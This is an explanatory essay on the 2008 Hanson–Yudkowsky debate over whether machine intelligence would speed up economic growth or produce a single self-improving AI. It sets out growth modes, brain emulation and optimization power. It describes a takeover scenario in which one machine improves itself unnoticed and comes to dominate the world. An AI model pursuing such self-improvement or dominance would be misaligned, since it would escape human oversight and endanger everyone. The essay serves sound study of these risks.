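# Hanson and Yudkowsky on the Singularity in June 2008

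## The two authors and the question in June 2008

In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in public about what would happen once machines could think as well as people. Both expected an enormous change. Hanson reasoned from economic history and expected the whole world economy to speed up, as it had with farming and then industry. Yudkowsky, who looked at how evolution and human brains produce designs, thought that an AI able to redesign itself would depart from all these past patterns, and that a single such machine might become more powerful than everyone else combined.

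Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where their June exchange ran from the 15th to the 23rd. A longer debate followed in November and December, and most people who have heard of the argument know it from that debate, usually under the name "foom", slang for one AI improving itself so fast that it outruns the rest of the world. The two men had already laid out the forecasting methods behind their later disagreement in June.

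### The authors and their blog

Hanson came to economics late. He took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago and, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He finished a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. By 2008 he was an associate professor of economics at George Mason and a pioneer of "idea futures", markets in which people bet on whether a claim will turn out to be true.

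Hanson had been writing about machine intelligence for at least ten years. His paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) analysed explosive growth in terms of the supply of and demand for investment. Human impatience limits the rate of return in the ordinary, slow mode of growth, whereas only the world's total wealth would limit investment in a fast mode. Historical trends pointed to a switch in roughly a century and a half, and a new technology could bring it sooner only by raising returns a great deal. Another paper, which he summarised on his page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, took up "uploads", human brains copied into computers. If engineers learned to make uploads before they could build a human-level AI from scratch, uploads would multiply quickly and wages would fall, though total wealth should rise. Hanson concluded that people would do better to accept uploads,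 or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them. In 2008 he still thought this route the more likely one, now under the name whole brain emulation, which means a computer model of a particular scanned brain that behaves as that brain would.

Yudkowsky was 28, going by the birth date in EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main concern was what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose final goals are good for people. If one machine might come to dominate the world, its goals matter a great deal. He had also written *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a chapter for a volume on global catastrophes, and a companion chapter on AI as a global risk.

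The two already knew each other. In the late 1990s Hanson edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a symposium on the idea of a coming technological break, and invited Yudkowsky, then in his late teens. He also invited the statistician I. J. Good and the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose estimates of ancient world output Hanson relied on in 2008.

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006. The Alignment Forum's entry on it describes a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make and how they might correct them. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it, with occasional posts from others such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2009 Yudkowsky and several others left for a new site, LessWrong, and Hanson kept the blog as his own. Because the blog was about bias, the June 2008 disagreement over the future of AI quickly became an argument about which forecasting habits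 mislead people, and each man suspected the other of a well-known bad habit.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity." In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he compared this change to the rise of human life on Earth. By 2008 people were using the word for at least three different things.

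The oldest of these predates the word "Singularity". Good published a paper on "ultraintelligent" machines in 1965, and *Technological singularity*, an archived Wikipedia article, credits him with the term "intelligence explosion". His idea was that people would build a machine good enough to help design a better one, which would be a better designer still, and so on. This is what Yudkowsky meant by "Singularity". In a later post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he wrote that he usually took the word to refer to the intelligence explosion.

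Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, had made a second meaning of "Singularity" famous. In his view, technology improves along an accelerating curve, best known from the steady fall in the price of computing, and anyone who extends the curve can estimate when machines will overtake people. Kurzweil also promised personal survival. John Horgan, a science journalist whose article Ross (2008) condensed in *IEEE Special Report The Singularity*, quoted him as expecting "immortal software-based humans".

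Hanson used "singularity" in the third and least common sense, to mean a sudden, lasting jump in the rate of growth. In a 2010 survey of singularity thinkers, George Dvorsky identified this usage as Hanson's own.

There have been several singularities by Hanson's definition, including the Industrial Revolution, but none by Good's. Kurzweil's definition does not require a sharp break, since the curve was always bending upward. Hanson's forecast also did not require machines to keep getting cleverer. He thought the economy would grow faster than it ever had if there were enough cheap machines that could do most human mental work about as well as humans do.

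Both men were skeptical of Kurzweil's version of the Singularity. Hanson objected that world output had grown at a fairly steady pace from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of recent acceleration. Yudkowsky distrusted extending any trend past a change in the causes that had produced it, and he raised the same objection against Hanson.

### The IEEE Spectrum issue

The discussion was prompted by the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, which was devoted to the singularity. The magazine is published by the main professional body for electrical engineers. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), a reprint of the press release of 16 May, lists the contents. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about whether machines could be conscious, and thought that some day they could. The physicist Richard Jones explained why tiny medical robots would not work as advertised, and the philosopher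 Alfred Nordmann criticized what he considered baseless extrapolation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote about people and machines growing more alike, and Vinge wrote the closing piece. Yudkowsky did not write for the issue.

In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction for IEEE Spectrum, Glenn Zorpette mocked the hope of escaping death by moving one's mind into a computer, and named Kurzweil as its leading spokesman. He also complained that the singularity debate "is too rarely a real argument", and said he had looked for contributors who, with a few exceptions, had not publicly taken a side.

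In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that economic growth had jumped before and might well jump again, most likely because of machines able to replace human labour. He mentioned the intelligence explosion as other people's view. He wrote that a few of its believers even imagined a single machine going through the whole series of improvements unnoticed within a week and then taking over the world. He named nobody, but this description is close to the possibility Yudkowsky worried about.

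The printed article opens more confidently than Hanson wished, with a prediction of a discontinuity "more dramatic than" the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On the blog, Hanson called this a bit too bold and quoted the sentence from his last draft, in which the economy "may" go through a change "just as dramatic". The difference matters a little for grading the forecast, because the draft only raises the possibility of a change about as large as the earlier ones, while the printed sentence predicts a larger one.

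In the same post he said that reading the whole issue had saddened him. He wrote that opponents rarely addressed one another's arguments and that only Vinge replied directly to other contributors, so each side could go on believing that the other had not understood it. He could offer to engage people himself, but he feared he was "too low status to be worth the bother".

Judging by the list of articles, the complaint was fair. An essay on consciousness doesn't help a reader judge whether growth would jump, and the case against medical nanorobots doesn't address Hanson's economics. The issue was also careless in smaller ways. Its "Who's Who" sorted thinkers by belief, and Bostrom objected that it had marked him as a true believer who expected the singularity within thirty years, even though it correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. Within days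 of complaining, though, Hanson had an opponent on his own blog who would engage with his argument.

### Inside and outside views

Much of the June argument depends on a distinction from psychology that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in a 1993 paper on why people in organisations make overconfident forecasts. Someone who takes the inside view considers the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and how events might unfold. Someone who takes the outside view puts those details aside and looks at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects", a phrase Hanson quoted in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). Forecasters call that class the reference class.

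An example from the EA Forum shows the difference. A team wants to know how long it will take to write a school curriculum. It can estimate the time for each unit, considering who will write it, and add up the weeks. Or it can find out how long other teams took to write similar curricula. Kahneman and Lovallo held that the second method is much more likely to give a realistic answer when people apply both with equal skill. They also held that people prefer the first anyway, because ignoring everything special about their own project can feel irresponsible.

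A reference class is easy to find for a curriculum but not for the arrival of machines as intelligent as people. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this in October 2005 on the extropy-chat mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that leads to an invention instead of looking at how long similar inventions have taken. Yudkowsky replied that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough, and that a proper outside view is one where you can look up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". Hanson answered that inside views are wrong so often that even a rough comparison with past cases usually does better. Neither changed the other's mind, and they returned to the disagreement in 2008 with a definite set of past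 cases to discuss.

### The exchange in order

Apart from the article, everything below appeared on Overcoming Bias.

- June 2008: *IEEE Spectrum* published Hanson's article. His post about the issue was up by 16 June at the latest, since he added a note to it on that day.
- 15 June: Hanson posted "In Innovation, Meta is Max", on the rare innovations that change how fast other innovations accumulate.
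- 19 June: In *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson asked how far the first groups to enter each new era of growth had pulled ahead of everyone else. The date follows from his next post, where he refers to this one as yesterday's.
- 20 June: "Outside View of Singularity" put these pieces together as a forecast, and warned readers to expect excuses for why the next case would be an exception.
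- 21 June: Yudkowsky answered with *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue that starts from Plato's argument that the living must come from the dead, as waking comes from sleeping. The date is in LessWrong's rerun of the post.
- About 21 June: Hanson replied in "Parsing the Parable", where he asked for plainer speaking. Yudkowsky's comment beneath it seems to treat the post of 20 June as the previous day's, which would put the reply on the 21st.
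- 22 June: Yudkowsky posted "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes". MinibearRex (2012), in a rerun of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, gives the date and the gist: two things that look alike need not work alike.
- 23 June: Yudkowsky set out his own position in "Optimization and the Singularity", and Hanson responded the same day with "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism".

Yudkowsky's replies can seem indirect because he was in the middle of a long series of essays on other subjects. The post just before his Plato dialogue was "Heading Toward Morality". He told Hanson that he could not write a long separate answer, and that anything he did write had to be general enough to build up the series. So although Hanson had wanted direct engagement, Yudkowsky first posted a parable, then an essay on analogy, and said what he thought would happen only on the third day.

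Readers often misdate the two posts of 23 June because of a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which MIRI collected the later debate. The foreword places the debate in "late 2008" and the first chapter dates from 12 November, but chapters 11 and 12 are the two June posts. They appear between Hanson's "AI Go Foom" and Yudkowsky's "Observing Optimization", both from November. The first of the June posts is retitled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", which suits Yudkowsky's usage and is also the title on the Read the Sequences site. Anyone reading straight through will naturally take Yudkowsky's essay for a reply to "AI Go Foom", which Hanson wrote some five months later.

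MIRI also left out the other June posts, so the book presents Yudkowsky's case without the forecast that provoked it. Hanson still relied on that forecast in November. When Yudkowsky asked him that month why one small team of inventors had failed to take over the world although earlier innovators had succeeded, Hanson referred him back to the 20 June post.

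## Hanson's position: growth rates jump when a new era begins

The world economy mostly grows smoothly, even though inventions arrive at irregular times and some matter far more than others. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson explained this by diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one of them makes the whole tractor only a little better. Computers gave twice the power for the money every couple of years, yet someone who used one for word processing barely noticed the new model. Most gains are small and come from the people who build and use things, so whatever people use more tends to improve more. Across a whole economy, the irregularities average out. Hanson could not find the effect of any particular technology in the post-war figures he relied on, which the economic historian Angus Maddison had compiled.

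Two forces could still change the growth rate slowly. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a bigger economy can try out more ideas, which speeds it up.

### Three eras, perhaps five

Growth has not been steady over longer periods. By DeLong's estimates, world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years. Then, within a few centuries, the doubling time fell to about 15 years. For the time before farming, Hanson used population to estimate output, since people who live near subsistence turn extra output into extra people. The population grew from some 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million humans over two million years, doubling every quarter of a million years. Hanson called each period of steady doubling a growth mode.

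| Growth mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Doublings | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | Size of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 16 | unknown |
| Hunting | Human population | about 250,000 years | 9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | World output | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | World output | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times |

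Hanson had done most of this work ten years earlier. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The figure for brains comes from fossils. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brains doubled relative to body size about every 50 million. Together these rates give a doubling of the largest brain every 34 million years, or 16 doublings since animals became common 550 million years ago. In the article, Hanson also suggested a still earlier era, in which the universe itself grew, and he called both early eras very speculative. Brain size isn't a kind of economic output, so there is no obvious reason why 16 doublings of brains should help predict how long the industrial era will last.

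### Working the forecast

If the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. A doubling time of fifteen years would then shrink to between 22 and 91 days, or about three weeks to three months. Hanson nevertheless wrote that the economy would soon double in a week to a month.

Hanson's date of around 2075 doesn't follow from the article's own numbers either. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven, so industry, which had already doubled ten times, looked overdue for a jump. If industry instead doubles 16 times, as brains did, it had six doublings left in 2008. At 15 years each, those would take until 2098.

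The growth-modes paper probably explains both gaps. Hanson first modelled world output as a plain sum of exponential curves, one for each mode, with the newest eventually outgrowing the others. The sum fitted well, with an average error of 1.8%, but required a fourth curve with a doubling time of 58 years that matched no recognisable era. The Industrial Revolution had been too gradual for a plain sum. He preferred to combine two modes x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A large a makes the switch between modes abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The best fit set a to 2.4 for the arrival of farming and only 0.094 for industry, with an average error of 1.7%.

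Because the transition is so slow, the world of 2000 was still in the middle of the Industrial Revolution on this fit. The industrial part of the economy would not outweigh the older part until 2020. It doubled every 6.3 years, a rate the world economy as a whole had yet to reach. If the forecast starts from 6.3 years instead of 15, a speedup of 60 to 250 times gives a doubling time of 38 to 9 days, close to Hanson's month and week. The same fit ends the industrial era in 2072 if it lasts as many doublings as the brain era, because the remaining doublings keep getting shorter. Hanson didn't show his working in the article, and he revised the paper again in October 2000, so this explanation is an inference.

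If Hanson based his forecast of a week to a month on the 6.3-year doubling time from his preferred fit, he mixed two sets of numbers, because he got the factor of 60 by comparing 900 years with 15. With 6.3 years instead of 15, the speedup from farming to industry is more than 140. Using the preferred fit throughout gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while using the article's own figures gives three weeks to three months. A doubling time of 6.3 years would also mean growth of more than 11% a year, so the world economy should have been speeding up noticeably, but Hanson stressed in the same article that it was not.

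The choice of curve matters a good deal. When Hanson (1998) first announced the idea on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. Doubling every four years would be a revolution, but a very different one from doubling every ten days. Hanson also checked what his models would have implied in 1900. The plain sum gave a 35-fold rise in world output over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. His preferred version gave only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. He concluded that such models are worse at predicting timing than growth rates, which is a reason to treat the 2075 date with caution.

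Hanson also estimated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from the trend. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold.

### Innovations that speed up innovation

Almost no invention causes a jump in growth rates. In his 15 June post on Overcoming Bias, "In Innovation, Meta is Max", Hanson counted perhaps four innovations that had, which he called meta-innovations: animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. Each raised the rate at which further improvements accumulated by a factor of 60 or more, in less time than one doubling took under the old growth mode, though at first it did little to raise the level of what people or animals could do.

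In Hanson's account, the first farmers were hardly better at getting food than their immediate ancestors, but were "mainly just better at getting better faster". Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every 900 years while the other doubles every 15. After 15 years, the first has grown by about 1% and the second has doubled.

The count of four depends partly on definition, because Hanson assumed that innovations appearing together had a common cause and counted them as one. Nobody has found a single cause for the Industrial Revolution, but in the growth-modes paper he tentatively suggested science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. This rapid growth fits his idea that a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy, though he admitted the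 evidence was weak.

He also noted that world totals can't reveal an innovation that mainly lets one group gain at the expense of others, so the historical record doesn't rule out very large predatory innovations.

### Why he expected copied brains

Most technologies can't cause a jump because each affects too little of the economy. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each account for a small percentage of a rich country's output. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the US economy. Labour is different because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly.

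In 1998 Hanson thought it unlikely that any single technology could quickly bring very fast growth, because something else always becomes a bottleneck. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, for example, but training people who understood both computers and a particular line of business was not. His later argument answers this doubt, because a machine that can do a trained person's work removes the bottleneck.

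Some people expected human-level AI soon after computers matched the brain's processing power. Others were entering common-sense knowledge by hand, as the Cyc project had been doing for 23 years. Hanson thought neither approach was likely to succeed soon. His best guess for success within a century was whole brain emulation, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the mind works. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record the type and position of every part of every neuron. They would then model how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the model of the brain on a fast enough computer. Hanson expected the scanners and computers within a few decades but thought the models of neuron parts might take longer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

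The economist Arnold Kling (2008) objected that a brain depends on its body's experiences. He argued that an emulator that had never lived in his body while he learned to catch a baseball couldn't make that body catch one. His readers had a good answer, which was that an accurate copy would include whatever the brain had learned. A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised the more serious objection that engineers would build AI long before they could copy a brain, just as they build aeroplanes rather than mechanical birds.

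### The rising sea

Machines had been taking over human tasks for centuries without causing explosive growth. To explain why the next step might be different, Hanson asked readers to picture a landscape of tasks. Tasks where people have the greatest advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and an ocean covers the tasks machines do better. The water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter.

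As machines take over more tasks, they lower some wages and raise others. They replace people at those tasks but make the remaining human tasks more valuable. When factories began to make cars by machine, saddle makers lost income and car designers gained it, because a good design could now be used in many more cars. Up to 2008, the gains had mostly outweighed the losses.

Hanson expected that if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, a small further drop in their cost would let them take over a huge number of tasks at once. A copy of a human brain would be about as good as a human at most mental tasks, so once it was cheap enough to use for one job, it would be cheap enough for many.

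He thought growth would then speed up for three reasons. A factory can make a worker much faster than parents and schools can, and this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would fall at that rate too. As people used more computers and spent more on developing them, computers would improve even faster.

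Hanson had put numbers on a similar argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. According to a passage that a reader quoted on Hanson's blog, growth in that model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. That is a tenfold speedup, well short of a factor of 60. Sandberg pointed out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the model leaves out the feedback from a faster economy to faster technical progress. In the 2008 argument, that feedback has to supply the rest of the speedup, but Hanson did not calculate how strong it would be. His forecast of a doubling time of a week to a month therefore rests much more on the historical pattern than on the economics of emulation.

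### Wages and capital

If a few jobs were still left to humans, for example because rich people wanted human waiters and entertainers, wages for those jobs could rise. If machines took over all work, wages would fall below what a human needs to live on. Either way, most income would go to people who owned land or businesses that built, supplied or maintained machines. Their wealth would grow about as fast as the economy, and Hanson thought a small part of it would be enough for humans to live on comfortably. But someone with no property would get none of this wealth, and he did not say in the article what that person would live on.

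The machines themselves would be poor, because cheap copying would make their number grow even faster than the economy, and competition would push their pay down to the cost of a tiny body, some energy and a network connection. Investors would train a few machines intensively and copy only the best, so the workforce might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile people. Hanson thought these results would hold whether the law treated the machines as slaves or as free workers in debt. He expected little danger of war, since groups that trade and live together seldom try to exterminate each other.

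### Thin data and a rival curve

Only two jumps have anything like economic data behind them. Those two cases are the endpoints of the 60 to 250 range, so the range does not indicate how far outside it a third jump might fall.

The data for the older eras are poor as well. Hanson had three population estimates for the whole hunting era: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and 4 million just before farming began. These imply steady growth, but three points can't show whether the population grew smoothly or repeatedly crashed and recovered. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found that the population figures in common use for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seemed to go back to a single speculative paragraph. DeLong's series uses the same figures. In June 2008 a reader of the blog noticed that the flattest stretch of DeLong's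 curve covered ancient Greece and Rome, when knowledge seemed to be growing fast. Hanson replied that historians disagree about the population of that period.

Errors like these only slightly weaken the claim that growth is far faster now than under farming. Getting an ancient population wrong by a factor of two adds or removes one doubling in an era that had about seven. But such errors make it very hard to tell a series of jumps from a smooth acceleration, which is the main rival to Hanson's account.

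In the rival model, growth speeds up continually as the economy gets bigger. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. David Roodman, an economist who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, writes the growth rate as s × y^B, where y is output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is above zero, each doubling is quicker than the last. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which makes each doubling take roughly two thirds as long as the one before. Doubling times shrink so fast that output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted a version with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He did not expect output to become infinite, but he took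 the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

Hanson had tried a simple curve of this accelerating kind in the growth-modes paper and found an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his own models. That comparison favors his models because they had more numbers to adjust. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman added that it was not a proper test because Hanson had never specified what pattern of errors would count against a model. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that continuous acceleration was the simpler idea and that three plain exponential curves fitted the years since 1500 terribly. Hanson's adjustable formula fits those years better, but that better fit comes with the 6.3-year doubling time.

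Roodman's own results partly support Hanson. When he fitted his model only to the years up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913, and since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. Hanson described a similar pattern of a sharp break followed by steady growth. Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce them. Hanson suggested that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This could explain why jumps happen, but not why the next one would be as large as the last.

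In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argued that the choice between the two models matters less than it seems, since both lead to an enormous acceleration this century. They differ mainly in how much warning people would get. Garfinkel was more critical of both models. He thought the Industrial Revolution might have been a one-off event, in which case the past gives little reason to expect another.

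Hanson responded to such doubts by writing that it would be foolish to be confident that old patterns will continue, but also foolish to ignore them. In the growth-modes paper, he told people who found the forecast too fantastic that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. That is a fair answer to incredulity, but it doesn't show that two cases make a reliable pattern.

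### Growth and emulation in 2026

No jump has come. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) puts average world growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, which means a doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 20 years each, Hanson's six remaining doublings would last until 2128. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, the median respondent expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year by 2030, and experts expected only about 4% even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. Economists gave that rapid scenario a 14% chance of arriving by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) gives a median date of 2047 based on the long record, though he grants that a reasonable look at present conditions suggests growth of 2.5% a year or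 less. Ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against Hanson, because in his illustration of a transition that starts in 2041, the growth rate is less than 0.4% above normal the year before.

Hanson was wrong to expect capable AI to come from brain emulation, which remains far off. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion. Capable AI came instead from machine learning, in which engineers train networks on large amounts of data, much as the commenter with the mechanical birds had expected. This doesn't undermine Hanson's three reasons for faster growth, which apply to any cheap machine that can do most mental work. But it weakens the case for a sudden flood, because the plateau depended on machines with a human mix of abilities, and these systems are far better at some tasks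 than at others. In the undated *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson wrote that human-level AI would probably not arrive until 2150. He argued that impressive demonstrations had come along every decade since 1950, and that one had misled him into an AI career in 1983. AI in 2026 does so much more than those demonstrations did that the comparison now looks weak. Hanson still expected economic growth to become "astronomical" once human-level AI arrived.

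## Yudkowsky's position: what matters is the process that produces designs

Hanson's growth modes describe how fast population and output grew, but not what caused each jump. Yudkowsky started with the causes in his essay of 23 June, now titled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He described the history of life in terms of the processes that produce good designs, and asked what would change once a machine could redesign itself.

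### Small targets in large spaces

If someone took a car apart and put the pieces back together at random, the result would almost certainly not roll, let alone carry a passenger. Working cars are a tiny target in a huge space of possible arrangements, yet car makers consistently hit it. Yudkowsky called anything that reliably hits such targets an optimization process. The space can contain designs, as when someone invents a machine, or possible futures, as when someone makes a plan.

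Natural selection also qualifies, even though it has no wishes. Genes that lead to more copies of themselves become more common, and over time this produces bodies that are very good at surviving and reproducing. Yudkowsky admitted that the description is only approximate, since neither people nor natural selection pursues a single consistent goal.

Four months later, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October 2008), Yudkowsky explained how to quantify the idea. He ranks all possible outcomes by how well they suit the process's goal, and p is the share that are at least as good as the one the process reached. The optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits. If an engineer picks one of a billion possible designs, and only 999 others are as good or better, p is one in a million and the optimization power is about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves p, so a p of one in a trillion gives about 40 bits.

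Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate this figure for most real problems. A commenter pointed out that it also ignores the number of attempts. Someone who tries a million designs at random and keeps the best will score about as high as someone who finds an equally good design straight away. Yudkowsky allowed for this by defining intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, but the measure itself doesn't include time or effort. The measure makes the June essay's terms more precise, but it doesn't help anyone work out how fast an AI would improve.

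### From natural selection to human brains

The June essay depends on separating the designs (the object level) from the process that produces them (the meta level). Before humans, the object level included cats and butterflies, and the meta level was mutation, mating and selection. A cat is far more complicated than the process that produced it.

Evolution is also very slow. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky used a standard formula from population genetics, in which a helpful gene takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N, where s is its reproductive advantage. If carriers have 3% more children and the population is 100,000, the gene needs 768 generations, or about 19,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation. Most such genes die out early, because each has only roughly a 2s chance of spreading through the population, or 6% here.

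Designs with several interdependent parts take evolution even longer. Suppose a second gene gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have the first. While just 1% of the population has the first gene, the second gives an average advantage of only 0.05% and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. This comparison slightly understates what evolution can do, since many genes can spread through a population at once, but it shows why selection has such difficulty assembling interdependent parts.

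Natural selection also can't plan ahead. Yudkowsky's example in *An Alien God* (2007) was the human retina, which has its light-sensitive cells behind the nerves and therefore a blind spot. An engineer would turn the cells around and reroute the nerves at the same time. A mutation that did only half of this would leave the animal blind, so selection would eliminate it.

The products of evolution have hardly ever changed how evolution works. Yudkowsky's exceptions were cells, which tie a group of genes to a common fate; DNA, which separates stored information from the molecules that do the work; and sex, which reshuffles genes. Biologists divide the history of life by such events, yet he thought a good programmer would come up with ideas like these in ten minutes. In November 2008, he explained that they are rare because a change that would speed up evolution in the long run dies out unless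 it also helps its carriers within a generation or two.

Animal brains were weak optimizers by comparison. A cat learns all its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies. A beaver can build a dam but could never work out how to build a beehive. Human brains were the first that could both design almost anything and build on what earlier generations had learned.

Yudkowsky accepted that writing and science changed the meta level to some extent, but he thought the changes were superficial, since people still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Whoever first discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewire his own brain to follow it. All the self-help books of the twentieth century could not turn an ordinary reader into Einstein, although the genetic differences involved are presumably small. Telling chimpanzees to test their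 ideas by experiment would achieve nothing, so the success of science must depend mostly on the human brain rather than on the instruction to experiment.

Yudkowsky calls both natural selection and the human brain protected meta levels, because the things they produce can rarely or never rewrite them.

### What happens when the designer redesigns itself

Progress can speed up even when the meta level is protected, because one invention makes others possible. Yudkowsky compared this to someone jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands without getting any better at jumping.

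Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own program could improve any part of the process that produced its designs. The laws of physics and, at first, the computer's basic instructions would stay fixed, but these don't do any designing. Nothing since the first living things had worked this way, he argued, because designs had always left the process that produced them almost unchanged.

He described the effect as folding a graph in on itself. The graph plots design effort against the quality of the resulting designs. In the past, the effort came from a source that stayed about the same within each epoch, so progress over time followed a fairly regular curve. With a self-improving AI, better designs also increase the effort, so progress over time would look completely different even if a given amount of effort still produced the same improvement as before. Yudkowsky therefore thought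 Hanson was wrong to plot output against time.

Yudkowsky gave no equations, but a small example makes his claim easier to judge. A designer who makes 10 improvements a year would make 100 in ten years.

- If each improvement also adds 1% of the designer's original speed, it makes about 172 in ten years.
- If each one makes the designer 1% faster than it was just before, the number becomes infinite shortly after the tenth year.
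- If each one makes the designer 1% faster but the next takes 1% more work, the two effects cancel and the total is 100 again.

So self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. The result depends on whether the designer gets better faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that each equal step forward might need exponentially more rewriting. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors and didn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain.

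This is weak evidence. Natural selection worked on those brains from outside, whereas the AI would have to find improvements to itself using whatever intelligence it had at that point. There is also no clear unit for comparing steps in intelligence, so nobody can say whether the steps were getting harder.

Yudkowsky did not claim that every self-modifying program would take off. He thought a weak one would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also conceded that his argument so far was reasoning by analogy, which could support qualitative predictions at best, and said he had other reasons he had not yet explained.

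### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2008) answered the same day in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He first noted that the two forecasts might not conflict. He had estimated the effect of the next big innovation, while Yudkowsky had described the effect of "full AGI", an artificial general intelligence able to rewrite itself completely. Neither had claimed that full AGI would come next. Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's contrast between surface analogies and deep causes. He argued that his own forecast drew on well-tested ideas about innovation from social science, while Yudkowsky's deep cause was a new, untested theory.

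So Hanson tried to test it. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth:

| Kind of innovation | Examples | Expected speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A new dominant optimization process | Natural selection, human brains with culture, full AGI | Largest |
| A change in how that process works | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
| A design that makes other designs possible | None named | Smaller still |

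If this ranking is right, the biggest accelerations in history should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science.

Hanson looked first at fossils. One source listed the main events as the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5 billion, single cells with nuclei at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction at 1.1 billion and many-celled animals at 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five, cells and sex, are on Yudkowsky's list, and human culture barely shows up in the fossil record by comparison. Some of Hanson's readers disputed the point about culture, since the large animals of North America disappeared around when people arrived. Hanson warned that the fossil record was too poor for a close match. It also could hardly have registered the start of natural selection, because there was no earlier life to compare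 it with.

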